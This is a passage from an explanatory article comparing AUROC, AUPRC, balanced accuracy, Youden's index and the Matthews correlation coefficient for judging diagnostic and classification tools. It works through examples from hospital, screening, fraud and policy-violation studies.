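| 0.60 | Healthy | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | Healthy | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | Ill | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.30 | Healthy | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | Healthy | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | Healthy | 4 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Each row gives one point on each curve. The ROC curve starts at the bottom left, moving up whenever the threshold passes an ill patient and right whenever it passes a healthy one. A perfect tool's curve would go straight up to the top left corner before moving right. The precision-recall curve starts at a precision of 1.00 and ends at 0.40, the prevalence, because the lowest threshold flags everybody.

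AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. The list contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The two highest-scoring patients with the condition each outscore all six patients without it, the one at 0.70 outscores five, and the one at 0.40 outscores three. The tool therefore orders 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect scores would give 1.

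AUPRC is the average precision over all levels of sensitivity. The usual estimate, called "average precision", averages the precision in each row where the tool finds another ill patient. Here those values are 1.00, 1.00, 0.75 and 0.57, which average 0.83. The two areas are this close by coincidence. In a large test set, random scores give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so the baseline changes from one population to another.

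Average precision also avoids an error that Davis and Goadrich (2006) demonstrated in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*. Joining distant points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines can greatly overstate the area under it, because precision doesn't change in a straight line as sensitivity rises. In their example, a tool tested on 433 cases and 56,164 negatives finds 2% of the cases without a false alarm and then does no better than chance. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, but the correct area is 0.031.

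### The same tool when the condition becomes rare

If each healthy patient in the list were replaced by ten with the same score, the group would contain four ill patients and 60 healthy ones. The tool would order 200 of 240 pairs correctly, so AUROC would still be 0.83. Precision would fall from 3/4 to 3/13 at the third ill patient and from 4/7 to 4/34 at the fourth, lowering average precision from 0.83 to 0.59.

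Baygin and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. They drew 100 scores for ill patients from a bell curve centred on 1.5 and 100 for healthy patients from one centred on 0. For a second test set, they kept the ill patients and repeated each healthy score 99 times.

| | 50% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and healthy patients | 100 and 100 | 100 and 9,900 |
| AUROC | 0.866 | 0.866 |
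| Average precision | 0.884 | 0.354 |
| Average precision of a random ranking | 0.512 | 0.011 |

The tool separates ill from healthy patients equally well in both sets, as AUROC shows, so the lower average precision does not mean that the ranking got worse. Relative to a random ranking, 0.354 is the better result, at about 32 times the baseline instead of 1.7 times.

The two settings are very different, however, for anyone who has to act on the results. A threshold of 1.5 finds about half of the ill patients in either set. Based on the bell curves, it also raises about seven false alarms in the balanced set and about 660 in the other, so precision falls from 0.88 to 0.07, a drop that AUROC does not reflect.

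### The case for precision-recall curves

Those 660 false alarms affect only 6.7% of the healthy patients, but there are 13 of them for every case found. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing measures, gives this as the reason AUROC can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) takes the same view, choosing between versions of a scan-reading model by their AUPRC because many abnormalities are rare.

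*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) is a widely read version of the argument for precision-recall curves. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated tools on two test sets, one with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases and the other with 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives. At one threshold, a tool found 500 of the positives in both sets, with 160 false alarms in the first and 1,600 in the second. Its precision was about 75% in the first set and 25% in the second, but both results sit at the same point on the ROC curve. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that people misread the ROC curve, not that the curve is wrong, because a specificity of 84% looks good even when, as in the second set, most of the tool's positive results are false alarms.

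They also simulated two tools with the same AUROC of 0.80, one good at early retrieval (finding cases among the very highest scores) and the other poor at it. The remaining rows of this table follow from the score distributions they used.

| | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUPRC with ten negatives per positive | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Cases found at a false positive rate of 1% | 32% | 4% |
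| False positive rate needed to find 95% of cases | 81% | 53% |

The two tools have the same AUROC but clearly different AUPRCs. For a user who can follow up only the highest scores, the tool with the higher AUPRC is far better. But the bottom row shows that the other tool finds nearly all the cases with far fewer false alarms. A screening programme might well prefer that tool, but would not have chosen it by comparing AUPRCs.

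AUROC and AUPRC can also rank programs differently on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier re-tested programs that search genomes for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. In a test set with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, one program had an AUROC of 0.886 and an AUPRC of 0.054, while another had an AUROC of 0.772 and an AUPRC of 0.106. Random scores would have given an AUPRC of about 0.008.

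Ozenne, Subtil and Maucort-Boulch (2015) applied the argument to medical tests in *The precision: recall curve overcame the optimism of the receiver operating characteristic curve*. They simulated a measurement such as a blood marker in diseased and healthy groups of various sizes, and compared the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves with the predictive values. They concluded that the ROC curve is too optimistic for rare diseases.

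#### A hospital example

Ventura, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, made the case with records of 17,018 patients admitted to 41 Brazilian hospitals with COVID-19. They trained one model to predict which patients would need dialysis (9.5% did) and another to predict which would die (18% did). The dialysis model had an AUROC of 0.928, which most readers would call excellent, but at the standard threshold of 50% it missed almost two-thirds of the patients who needed dialysis. They point out that a hospital without a dialysis unit could lose the chance to transfer those patients early.

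| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.372 | 0.966 | 0.539 |
| 20% | 0.701 | 0.910 | 0.449 |
| 10% | 0.837 | 0.868 | 0.400 |

These figures show that AUROC is not enough to judge a tool, but they do not show that the AUROC was misleading here. At a threshold of 10%, the model found 84% of the dialysis patients, with three false alarms for every two cases. It ranked patients well, as the AUROC indicated, but the 50% threshold was a poor choice for a serious event that affects one patient in ten. An AUPRC would not have revealed the poor threshold either, since it also covers all thresholds.

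Ventura and colleagues also describe the precision-recall curve for dialysis as close to random because it approaches the diagonal. The diagonal represents chance on a ROC plot, but on a precision-recall plot chance is a flat line at the prevalence, here 9.5%. A precision of 0.40 at a sensitivity of 0.84 is therefore more than four times the precision expected by chance.

In another of their experiments, discarding many of the survivors from the training data cut the F1 score for predicting death from 0.721 to 0.345. AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.809, which they consider a modest drop that masks the damage. But that drop means that, among pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the share the model put in the wrong order rose from 5.5% to 19.1%, more than threefold.

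#### A fraud example

Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026) go further in *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, advising against AUROC as the main measure when positive cases are very rare. Their data are not medical, but one test set is an extreme case, with 148 frauds among 85,443 credit card transactions. The table shows three of their 20 models. The second row is the same kind of model as the first, but trained on data to which a method called ADASYN had added artificial frauds.

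| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | Frauds found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.953 | 0.708 | 92 | 15 |
| Logistic regression with ADASYN | 0.968 | 0.711 | 132 | 6,595 |
| Random forest | 0.934 | 0.821 | 113 | 5 |

Imani and colleagues emphasise the model with 6,595 false alarms, which has one of the higher AUROCs. Its AUPRC is also slightly higher than that of the model with 15 false alarms. The artificial frauds barely changed the ranking but generally raised the model's scores, so many more transactions passed the same threshold. Neither AUROC nor AUPRC measures that shift. In their summary, Imani and colleagues report that adding artificial frauds by a similar method lowered logistic regression's AUPRC from 0.821 to 0.704, but 0.821 is the random forest's value. Logistic regression started at 0.708.

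The comparison with the random forest is better evidence for AUPRC. The random forest has a lower AUROC than both versions of logistic regression but the highest AUPRC. It found more frauds than plain logistic regression, with a third as many false alarms, so a bank whose staff can investigate only a hundred or so transactions would be right to prefer it.

### How each area weighs a mistake

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute the claim that AUPRC is the better measure for comparing models when positive cases are rare. They begin with a formula for each area. Take the score of each ill patient in turn as the threshold, and note the false positive rate and the share of all patients whom the tool flags. With p as the prevalence:

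AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (false positive rate / share flagged)

In the list of ten patients, setting the threshold at each of the four ill patients gives false positive rates of 0, 0, 1/6 and 1/2. Their average is 0.167, so AUROC is 1 − 0.167 = 0.833. The shares of all patients flagged at these thresholds are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Dividing each false positive rate by the share flagged gives 0, 0, 0.417 and 0.714, which average 0.283. Multiplying by 0.6, the share of patients who are healthy, gives 0.170, so AUPRC is 1 − 0.170 = 0.830. Both results match the earlier calculations.

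AUROC weights every false positive equally. AUPRC divides the false positive rate at each threshold by the share of patients flagged, which is small at high thresholds, so a false positive among the highest scores lowers AUPRC much more than one with a lower score. The AUPRC formula also multiplies by 1 − p, where p is the prevalence, and this factor is the same for every tool tested on the same patients.

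McDermott and colleagues then ask how much each area increases when a developer corrects one mistake, meaning an ill patient who scores just below a healthy one. The list contains two such mistakes, and the developer can correct either one by swapping the two patients' scores.

| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Swap the patients at 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.893 |
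| Swap the patients at 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.875 | 0.854 |

They prove that any such correction raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC by more if the scores are higher. The proof does not require the condition to be rare.

Which correction is more useful depends on what the tool is for. If a clinic has only three appointments, the upper swap raises the number that go to ill patients from two to three, and the lower swap makes no difference. A programme that must find all four ill patients benefits only from the lower swap, which reduces its false alarms from three to two. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC when missed cases are very harmful, as in early screening for cancer, and also when nobody yet knows how doctors will use the tool.

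#### Groups with different prevalence

Another of their theorems concerns fairness when a test set mixes two groups and the condition is far rarer in one of them. The correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve two people from the higher-prevalence group, because people in the low-prevalence group seldom get high scores and AUPRC gives most weight to high scores. The proof assumes that the tool is perfectly calibrated in the low-prevalence group, and the result becomes exact only as the prevalence there approaches zero.

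To see whether the effect appears in less extreme conditions, McDermott and colleagues simulated scores for two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. A program improved the scores step by step, each time choosing the change that most raised either AUROC or AUPRC. The scores improved about equally in both groups when AUROC was the target, but much more in the 5% group when AUPRC was the target. In a more realistic version, the program chose among 15 random reshufflings of the scores, and AUROC in the 1% group fell. Each group had only 100 or 200 people, so the 1% group would have contained one or two cases, and the size of the effect may not carry over to larger groups.

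The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four public datasets, one of them made up of hospital records, and compared results by sex and by race. They tested whether models with a high overall AUPRC performed better in the higher-prevalence group more often than models with a high AUROC did. The results were mixed when the two groups had similar prevalences. The tendency grew with the difference in prevalence (rank correlation 0.905), but that correlation is based on eight comparisons, and they describe the effect as mild. Developers whose patients come from groups with very different prevalences should take this risk seriously, but nobody has yet shown how much harm it does in practice.

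#### How the claim spread

With the help of a language model, McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is better than the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for comparing models when positive cases are rare. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation is to Davis and Goadrich, who argued that the precision-recall curve is more informative when the classes are very unequal in size, but not that the area under it should decide between models. Imani and colleagues also miscite them, crediting them with a proof that AUPRC is strictly more informative than AUROC for rare cases.

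### Does rarity matter at all?

Van Calster and colleagues, who approach the question from medical statistics and share no authors with McDermott and colleagues, see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". In their view, AUROC measures only how well the probabilities separate people with and without the condition, and does so at any prevalence. AUPRC mixes that separation with the prevalence and, like F1, ignores true negatives. They argue that if AUPRC is lower than AUROC for a rare condition, it is because the two areas measure different things, not because AUROC exaggerates.

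The disagreement arises partly because the researchers are asking different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier, and Ventura and colleagues, mostly ask whether a reader can tell from an AUROC how a tool will perform in use, and the answer is no. McDermott and colleagues ask which area under the curve should be used to choose between two models. For that purpose, the better model needs to get the higher value, but it does not matter whether the values look flatteringly high. They accept that AUROC is a poor way to communicate performance when positive cases are rare.

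Rarity still has an indirect effect, through the threshold. Suppose scores follow the two bell curves used by Baygin and colleagues, and a doctor acts on any risk of 10% or more. If half the patients are ill, a patient reaches that risk at a score of −0.71, and the tool flags 99% of ill patients and 76% of healthy ones. If 1% are ill, a patient needs a score of 2.35, and the tool flags 20% of ill patients and 0.9% of healthy ones. At 1%, the doctor uses only the far left end of the ROC curve, so AUROC mostly describes thresholds this doctor would never choose.

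This complicates the advice to use AUROC for cancer screening. When a disease is very rare, even a low risk threshold can fall near the top of the ranking. But this depends on both the prevalence and the threshold. At the same 1% prevalence, a doctor who acts on a risk of 1% would flag 77% of ill patients and 23% of healthy ones, which is well away from the left end of the ROC curve. AUPRC's supporters therefore raise a real question, and the answer is to examine the tool at the thresholds doctors would use, as net benefit does directly.

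### One set of counts, two summaries

On a single test set, ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information. Davis and Goadrich proved that each point on one curve corresponds to exactly one point on the other, as long as the tool finds at least one case. Anyone who has one curve and the numbers of people with and without the condition can draw the other curve, using the earlier method for recovering specificity from sensitivity and precision.

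They also proved that if one tool's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's either, and vice versa. A tool that is better at every threshold therefore has the larger area under both curves. The two areas can rank the tools differently only when the curves cross, meaning each tool is better over part of the range.

When they do disagree, the difference can be enormous. Davis and Goadrich constructed two rankings of 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases.

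| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Ranking II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

Ranking I puts more than half of the positive cases at the very top and scatters the rest far down the list. The figures for Ranking II fit a tool that places all 20 cases in its top 520, spread evenly among 500 false alarms. Ranking I would suit a service that can check only a dozen people. A service that must find every case would do better with Ranking II, because it could rule out three-quarters of the negatives without missing a case. Both areas describe these rankings correctly, but each measures a property that matters to only some users.

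Precision-recall curves can also make differences between models easier to see. Davis and Goadrich show two cancer detection models whose ROC curves look similar and close to perfect, while their precision-recall curves show a clear gap between the models and much room for improvement. A precision-recall curve is sensible when readers need to know how many false alarms to expect, provided that the test set has a realistic prevalence. If developers have added extra positive cases, the curve is too high for the same reason that F1 is.

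### When the highest scores matter most

AUPRC's emphasis on high scores suits users with little capacity for follow-up. If a hospital can offer 20 extra scans a week, the best tool is the one that puts the most ill patients in its top 20, and mistakes further down the list don't matter. McDermott and colleagues give the example of choosing molecules for drug trials, where only the most promising candidates go on to expensive tests. They limit this to cases where fairness between groups is not at stake, and advise against AUPRC if a hospital has to distribute the scans among groups with different prevalences.

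Even then, AUPRC is only a rough guide because it averages precision over all levels of sensitivity, including those that would require hundreds of scans. The hospital could instead calculate the proportion of the top 20 patients who are ill, which is the precision at the threshold it will use.

Flach and Kull (2015) raise a further objection that applies even where true negatives add no value. AUPRC takes the ordinary average of precision values, while the F-score uses the harmonic mean. Suppose a tool's precision is 1.00 over half the range of sensitivity and 0.10 over the other half. The ordinary average is 0.55. But the tool flags one person for each case it finds in the first half and ten in the second, an average of 5.5, which corresponds to a precision of 0.18. A short stretch of very high precision can therefore make a tool look efficient when most of the cases it finds come with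 many false alarms.

Partial AUROC also concentrates on the relevant thresholds, by covering only the part of the ROC curve where sensitivity or specificity reaches some minimum. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues calculated a partial AUROC of 0.14 for sensitivities of at least 0.80. The maximum is 0.20, so specificity averages about 70% over that range.

Van Calster and colleagues included the partial area calculation only to illustrate the measure, and they advise against it. Requiring at least 90% sensitivity can lead to very different risk thresholds depending on the tool's specificity and the prevalence. The sensitivity required should depend on the harms involved, which a fixed minimum does not take into account. A partial area also loses the full ROC area's simple interpretation as the chance that the tool ranks a patient with the condition above one without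 it.

### What AUROC cannot show

AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the scores, so neither measures calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if a developer divided all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100, its AUROC would stay at 0.91, although even women at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for more extensive surgery. In the simulation of squeezed and stretched probabilities described earlier, all three versions had an AUROC of 0.825.

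AUROC also gives no information about any particular threshold, and published ROC curves often omit the thresholds. Verbakel, Steyerberg and colleagues (2020), in *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 1*, examined 86 studies that tested a prediction model on new patients. Of these, 52 printed a ROC curve without any thresholds, and only one printed a curve with several. A reader of a curve without thresholds can see that some threshold gave, for example, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%, but not which one.

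Their own example concerns men treated with chemotherapy for testicular cancer that had spread. Surgeons want to remove lymph nodes that still contain tumour and leave those that contain only dead tissue. A model to predict which men still had tumour had an AUROC of 0.77 in 550 new patients. At a threshold of 20%, which earlier researchers had considered clinically reasonable, its sensitivity was 99% and its specificity 7%. Surgeons following the model at that threshold would have operated on 93% of the men without remaining tumour, which they could not have learned from the AUROC. An extended model with two more blood markers had an AUROC of 0.80 and a specificity of 16% at the same threshold.

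The shape of a ROC curve is also unstable in small studies. Verbakel and colleagues drew repeated samples from one simulated population and found that the curves still varied considerably with 500 patients, even among samples with the same AUROC. They prefer to plot sensitivity and the false positive rate against the risk threshold, so that a doctor can look up both rates at the threshold that matters. This plot also varies between samples, but the doctor needs only one or two points on it.

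Finally, no AUROC, however high, proves that a tool is useful. AUROC treats all pairs of patients alike and doesn't account for the harm of a missed case or a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues stress that this is true whether the condition is common or rare. The testicular cancer model and the Brazilian dialysis model were each barely useful at some thresholds and quite useful at others, while their AUROCs stayed the same.

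## What do balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient add?

Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) both use true negatives, so a tool that wrongly flags most healthy people cannot score high on either. Like F1, each reduces the two-by-two table to one number, and so makes an assumption about how bad false positives are compared with false negatives.

### Balanced accuracy and Youden's index

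Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Youden's index, often written J, is their sum minus 1:

Balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Youden's index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

In the running example, where sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.90, balanced accuracy is 0.85 and Youden's index (J) is 0.70. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so the two always rank tools in the same order. A perfect tool scores 1 on both, while a tool that flags ill and healthy people at the same rate scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy and 0 on Youden's index.

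Youden's index is also the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. The tool in the example flags 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, a difference of 70 percentage points. W. J. Youden proposed the index for diagnostic tests in 1950, but C. S. Peirce had published the same formula in 1884, during the debate over Finley's tornado forecasts. Those forecasts score 0.52 on the index, while never forecasting a tornado scores 0.

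*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) explains Youden's index with the example of a yes-or-no exam. A student who copies half the answers from the answer sheet and guesses the rest has a Youden's index of 0.5 on average, regardless of how many correct answers are "yes" or how often the student guesses "yes".

Both measures fix two weaknesses of F1. First, they give ill and healthy people equal weight. In the three clinics where the tool had an F1 of 0.80, its balanced accuracy is 0.50, 0.80 and 0.89, and the score of 0.50 correctly shows that the tool is useless in Clinic A. Second, both measures stay the same when prevalence changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity do too.

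### The costs hidden in Youden's index

Youden's index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, but a missed case lowers it more than a false alarm does when fewer than half the people tested are ill. In the running example of 100 ill and 900 healthy people, one more missed case lowers sensitivity by 1/100 and one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/900, so the missed case lowers the index nine times as much. At a prevalence of p, this ratio is (1 − p) / p, which is 1 at 50% prevalence, 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%.

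A doctor with a 10% threshold also accepts up to nine false alarms per case found. When the doctor's threshold equals the prevalence, net benefit is the prevalence multiplied by Youden's index. In the running example that is 0.10 × 0.70, or 0.07, the same as before. The tool with the highest balanced accuracy is therefore the best one for a doctor whose threshold happens to equal the prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues object to Youden's index for this reason.

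Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, derives the same weighting and quotes Youden's original claim that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". That is true only at a prevalence of 50%. Smits illustrates the problem with an invented test that has three thresholds, applied to two groups of 120 people, one with a prevalence of 25% and the other 75%. Each threshold's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. For someone who considers both mistakes equally bad, Smits's calculation favours the strictest threshold in the first group and the middle one in the second. Youden's index selects the middle threshold in both. It treats a missed case as being as bad as three false alarms in the first group, and a false alarm as being as bad as three missed cases in the second. Smits doubts that any oncologist would judge a missed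 lung cancer differently in men and women merely because the disease is more common in men.

*Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) still mistakenly describes the index as giving equal weight to false positives and false negatives, although it adds that the index rarely fits real clinical needs.

Baygin and colleagues applied five thresholds to 2,000 simulated patients, and their results show the effect of the hidden weighting. Prevalence was 10%, so maximising Youden's index treats a missed case as equivalent to 9 false alarms, but they had assumed that it was as bad as 20. The last column gives the cost per 1,000 patients recalculated with a ratio of 9 to 1.

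| Threshold | Missed cases | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Cost at 20 to 1 | Cost at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.280 | 10 | 348 | 0.878 | 274.0 | 219.0 |
| 0.353 | 16 | 239 | 0.894 | 279.5 | 191.5 |
| 0.415 | 22 | 176 | 0.896 | 308.0 | 187.0 |
| 0.500 | 36 | 108 | 0.880 | 414.0 | 216.0 |
| 0.568 | 44 | 67 | 0.871 | 473.5 | 231.5 |

The threshold with the highest balanced accuracy has the lowest weighted error at a ratio of 9 to 1, but only the third lowest at 20 to 1. It is still a better choice than the F1-maximising threshold of 0.568 at both ratios.

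Smits accepts that the implied weighting sometimes makes sense. When a condition is rare, a positive screening result may lead only to a visit to the doctor, so it is reasonable to treat missed cases as much worse than false alarms. When a condition is common and a positive result leads to an invasive procedure, the opposite may be reasonable. Smits objects to using the index by default. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a 2025 paper that recommends the index, says that deciding which mistake matters more is a clinical question and not a statistical one. But a researcher who picks a threshold by maximising the index has already weighted the two mistakes, in a ratio set by the prevalence.

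### Where balanced accuracy misleads

Balanced accuracy does not depend on prevalence, so it cannot show what share of flagged people are healthy. The screening model from the accuracy paradox example has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 at a prevalence of 1%. Its balanced accuracy is higher than the running example's, at 0.875 compared with 0.85, but its precision is lower, at 0.139 compared with 0.47. It raises about six false alarms for every case it finds.

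Whether six false alarms per case are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. For a doctor who would accept up to nine false alarms per case, the model's net benefit is 0.0025, slightly better than flagging nobody. For a doctor who would accept up to four, it is −0.004, so the model does more harm than good. Balanced accuracy is 0.875 in both situations because it doesn't depend on how many false alarms a doctor would accept.

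Balanced accuracy also treats a gain in sensitivity as offsetting an equal loss of specificity. One of Assel and Vickers's four cancer tests has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and another has these figures reversed. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.75, but at a prevalence of 20% the second is clearly better for doctors who would do up to ten biopsies to find one cancer. At that prevalence, the two tests are equally good only for a doctor who would do up to five, which is a threshold of 20%.

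### Comparing how common a condition is

Balanced accuracy has a stronger justification when the aim is to compare how common a condition is in two groups, and not to treat individual patients. A health service might run the same software on records from two regions to find out which has more undiagnosed diabetes. The share of people the tool flags depends on the true prevalence p as follows:

Share flagged = false positive rate + Youden's index × p

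The tool in the running example would flag 17% of people in a region with a true prevalence of 10%, and 24% in a region with a true prevalence of 20%. Both figures are too high, but they differ by 7 percentage points, which is the true difference of 10 points multiplied by the tool's Youden's index of 0.70. Collot and colleagues derive this relation and use it to argue for balanced accuracy. A tool with an index of 1 reproduces the true difference exactly, and a tool with an index of 0 flags the same share of people in every region.

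The relation holds only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. If specificity were 0.85 instead of 0.90 in the second region, the tool would flag 28% of people there, and the measured difference would be 11 percentage points instead of 7. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for the software they study, which checks the output of language models and may be more lenient towards models related to it.

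Another option for this purpose is to choose the threshold at which the share of people flagged equals the known prevalence, as the Parkinson's study does. The numbers of false positives and false negatives are then equal, but only at that prevalence. In a group where the condition is more or less common, the share flagged again understates the difference in prevalence.

### Collot and colleagues' experiments

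Collot and colleagues compared two programs that look for policy violations. At a prevalence of 8.3%, Program B had a slightly higher F1 than Program A. B also had higher accuracy and macro F1, but A had higher balanced accuracy.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| TP / FN | 63 / 20 | 47 / 36 |
| FP / TN | 133 / 784 | 69 / 848 |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
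| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Net benefit at a 30% threshold | 0.006 | 0.017 |

They call A the better program and say that the other measures would have led to the wrong choice. If these were diagnostic tools, the better one would depend on the disease. A finds 16 more cases than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four per extra case. A is therefore better for a doctor whose threshold is below 20%, and B is better above that. Balanced accuracy counts a missed case as equal to 11 false alarms at this prevalence, while F1 counts it as equal to about three. The measures disagree because the break-even ratio of four lies between these values.

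Collot and colleagues wanted to compare how often different language models break the policy. Program A preserves 61% of a true difference in violation rates and B preserves 49%, so A's measured differences are about a quarter larger. But A also flags more texts, 19.6% compared with B's 11.6%, which makes its measured rates vary about a quarter more from sample to sample. In samples of the same size, the two programs are therefore almost equally likely to detect a small difference near this prevalence.

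In a second comparison, at a prevalence of 20%, the less suitable program has the higher balanced accuracy. Program A had a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, and Program B had 0.20 and 1.00. Balanced accuracy is 0.61 for A and 0.60 for B, and Collot and colleagues prefer A. But B produces no false positives, so its measured rates vary much less. Relative to that variation, its measured difference between two groups is about 16% larger than A's. Balanced accuracy measures how much a tool shrinks a true difference, but not how reliably a limited sample will reveal it.

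For broader evidence, Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 scenarios. Each had five language models that broke the policy in 1% to 50% of their answers, and three programs whose sensitivities and false positive rates were drawn at random between 0 and 1. For each measure, they picked the program with the highest score on a labelled test set, then checked whether it was also the best of the three at ranking the five models.

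| Measure used to choose | Chose the best program | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Picking at random would succeed about a third of the time. In further runs, balanced accuracy had the smallest loss at every test-set prevalence tried. When violations became very rare, its loss grew only slightly, while the loss from choosing by accuracy more than doubled.

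The simulation probably exaggerates the gap between balanced accuracy and F1 for real tools. Half of its programs had a false positive rate higher than their sensitivity, which makes them worse than guessing, and developers would rarely consider such a diagnostic tool. F1 can favour one of these programs if it flags nearly everything. At a prevalence of 30%, a program with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.95 has an F1 of 0.44, while one with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.40 has an F1 of 0.41. The paper also gives two different sets of sample sizes for the main run, so the exact percentages are hard to reproduce.

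### The Matthews correlation coefficient

MCC is the correlation between the tool's answers and the truth, with each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC ranges from −1, when every answer is wrong, to 1, when every answer is right. It is 0 when the tool flags ill and healthy people at the same rate. In the running example it is (80 × 810 − 90 × 20) / √(170 × 100 × 900 × 830), or 0.56. If a tool flags everybody or nobody, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and MCC is usually set to 0.

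Matthews introduced the coefficient (MCC) in 1975 to compare predicted and observed protein structures, but the idea is older. Doolittle's measure from the 1880s is 0.142 for Finley's tornado forecasts, which is the square of their MCC, 0.377.

When a tool is better than chance, MCC is the square root of Youden's index times the matching index for the predictive values (precision plus negative predictive value minus 1). In the running example, the two indices are 0.700 and 0.446, which again gives an MCC of 0.56.

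Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend MCC over F1 and accuracy in all fields. In one of their examples, a tool tests 91 ill and 9 healthy people. It finds 90 of the ill people and wrongly flags all 9 healthy ones. Its F1 is 0.95 and its accuracy 0.90, but its MCC is −0.03. The example is a strong argument against relying on F1, but it doesn't favor MCC in particular, because balanced accuracy is 0.49 here and also shows that the tool is useless.

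A year later, Chicco and colleagues argued against balanced accuracy. They point out that a high MCC guarantees high sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value, while a high balanced accuracy guarantees only three of the four, because either precision or negative predictive value can still be very low. In their most extreme example, 100,000 people are ill and 10 are healthy, and the tool classifies about 90% of each group correctly. Balanced accuracy is 0.90, but only 9 of the 10,009 people who test negative are healthy, and MCC is 0.03.

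They call balanced accuracy clearly misleading in that example. In another example from the same paper, a tool with 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity tests for a disease that affects one person in a thousand. MCC is only 0.14, but here they warn readers not to mistake the tool for a random guesser. A positive result raises the chance of disease from 0.1% to 1.9%, and a negative result lowers it to about 0.001%, so the tool could identify people who almost certainly do not need further tests. Apart from the exact error rates, the two examples are the same, with the labels "ill" and "healthy" swapped. In both, MCC is low because one predictive value is low, which is almost unavoidable when one group is tiny.

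They also compared four prediction methods on gene data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. MCC ranked a decision tree first, and balanced accuracy ranked naïve Bayes first. This is weak evidence for either measure, because each test set contained only about 12 people. In Chicco and Jurman's earlier paper, which used the same data, a radial support vector machine came last of five methods, with an MCC of 0.29. In the later paper it came second of four, with 0.42.

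### Objections to MCC

MCC depends on prevalence, but less steeply than F1. The table uses Baygin and colleagues' tool with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90.

| Prevalence | Balanced accuracy | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.850 | 0.704 | 0.842 |
| 20% | 0.850 | 0.656 | 0.727 |
| 10% | 0.850 | 0.559 | 0.593 |
| 5% | 0.850 | 0.446 | 0.432 |
| 1% | 0.850 | 0.225 | 0.137 |
| 0.1% | 0.850 | 0.074 | 0.016 |

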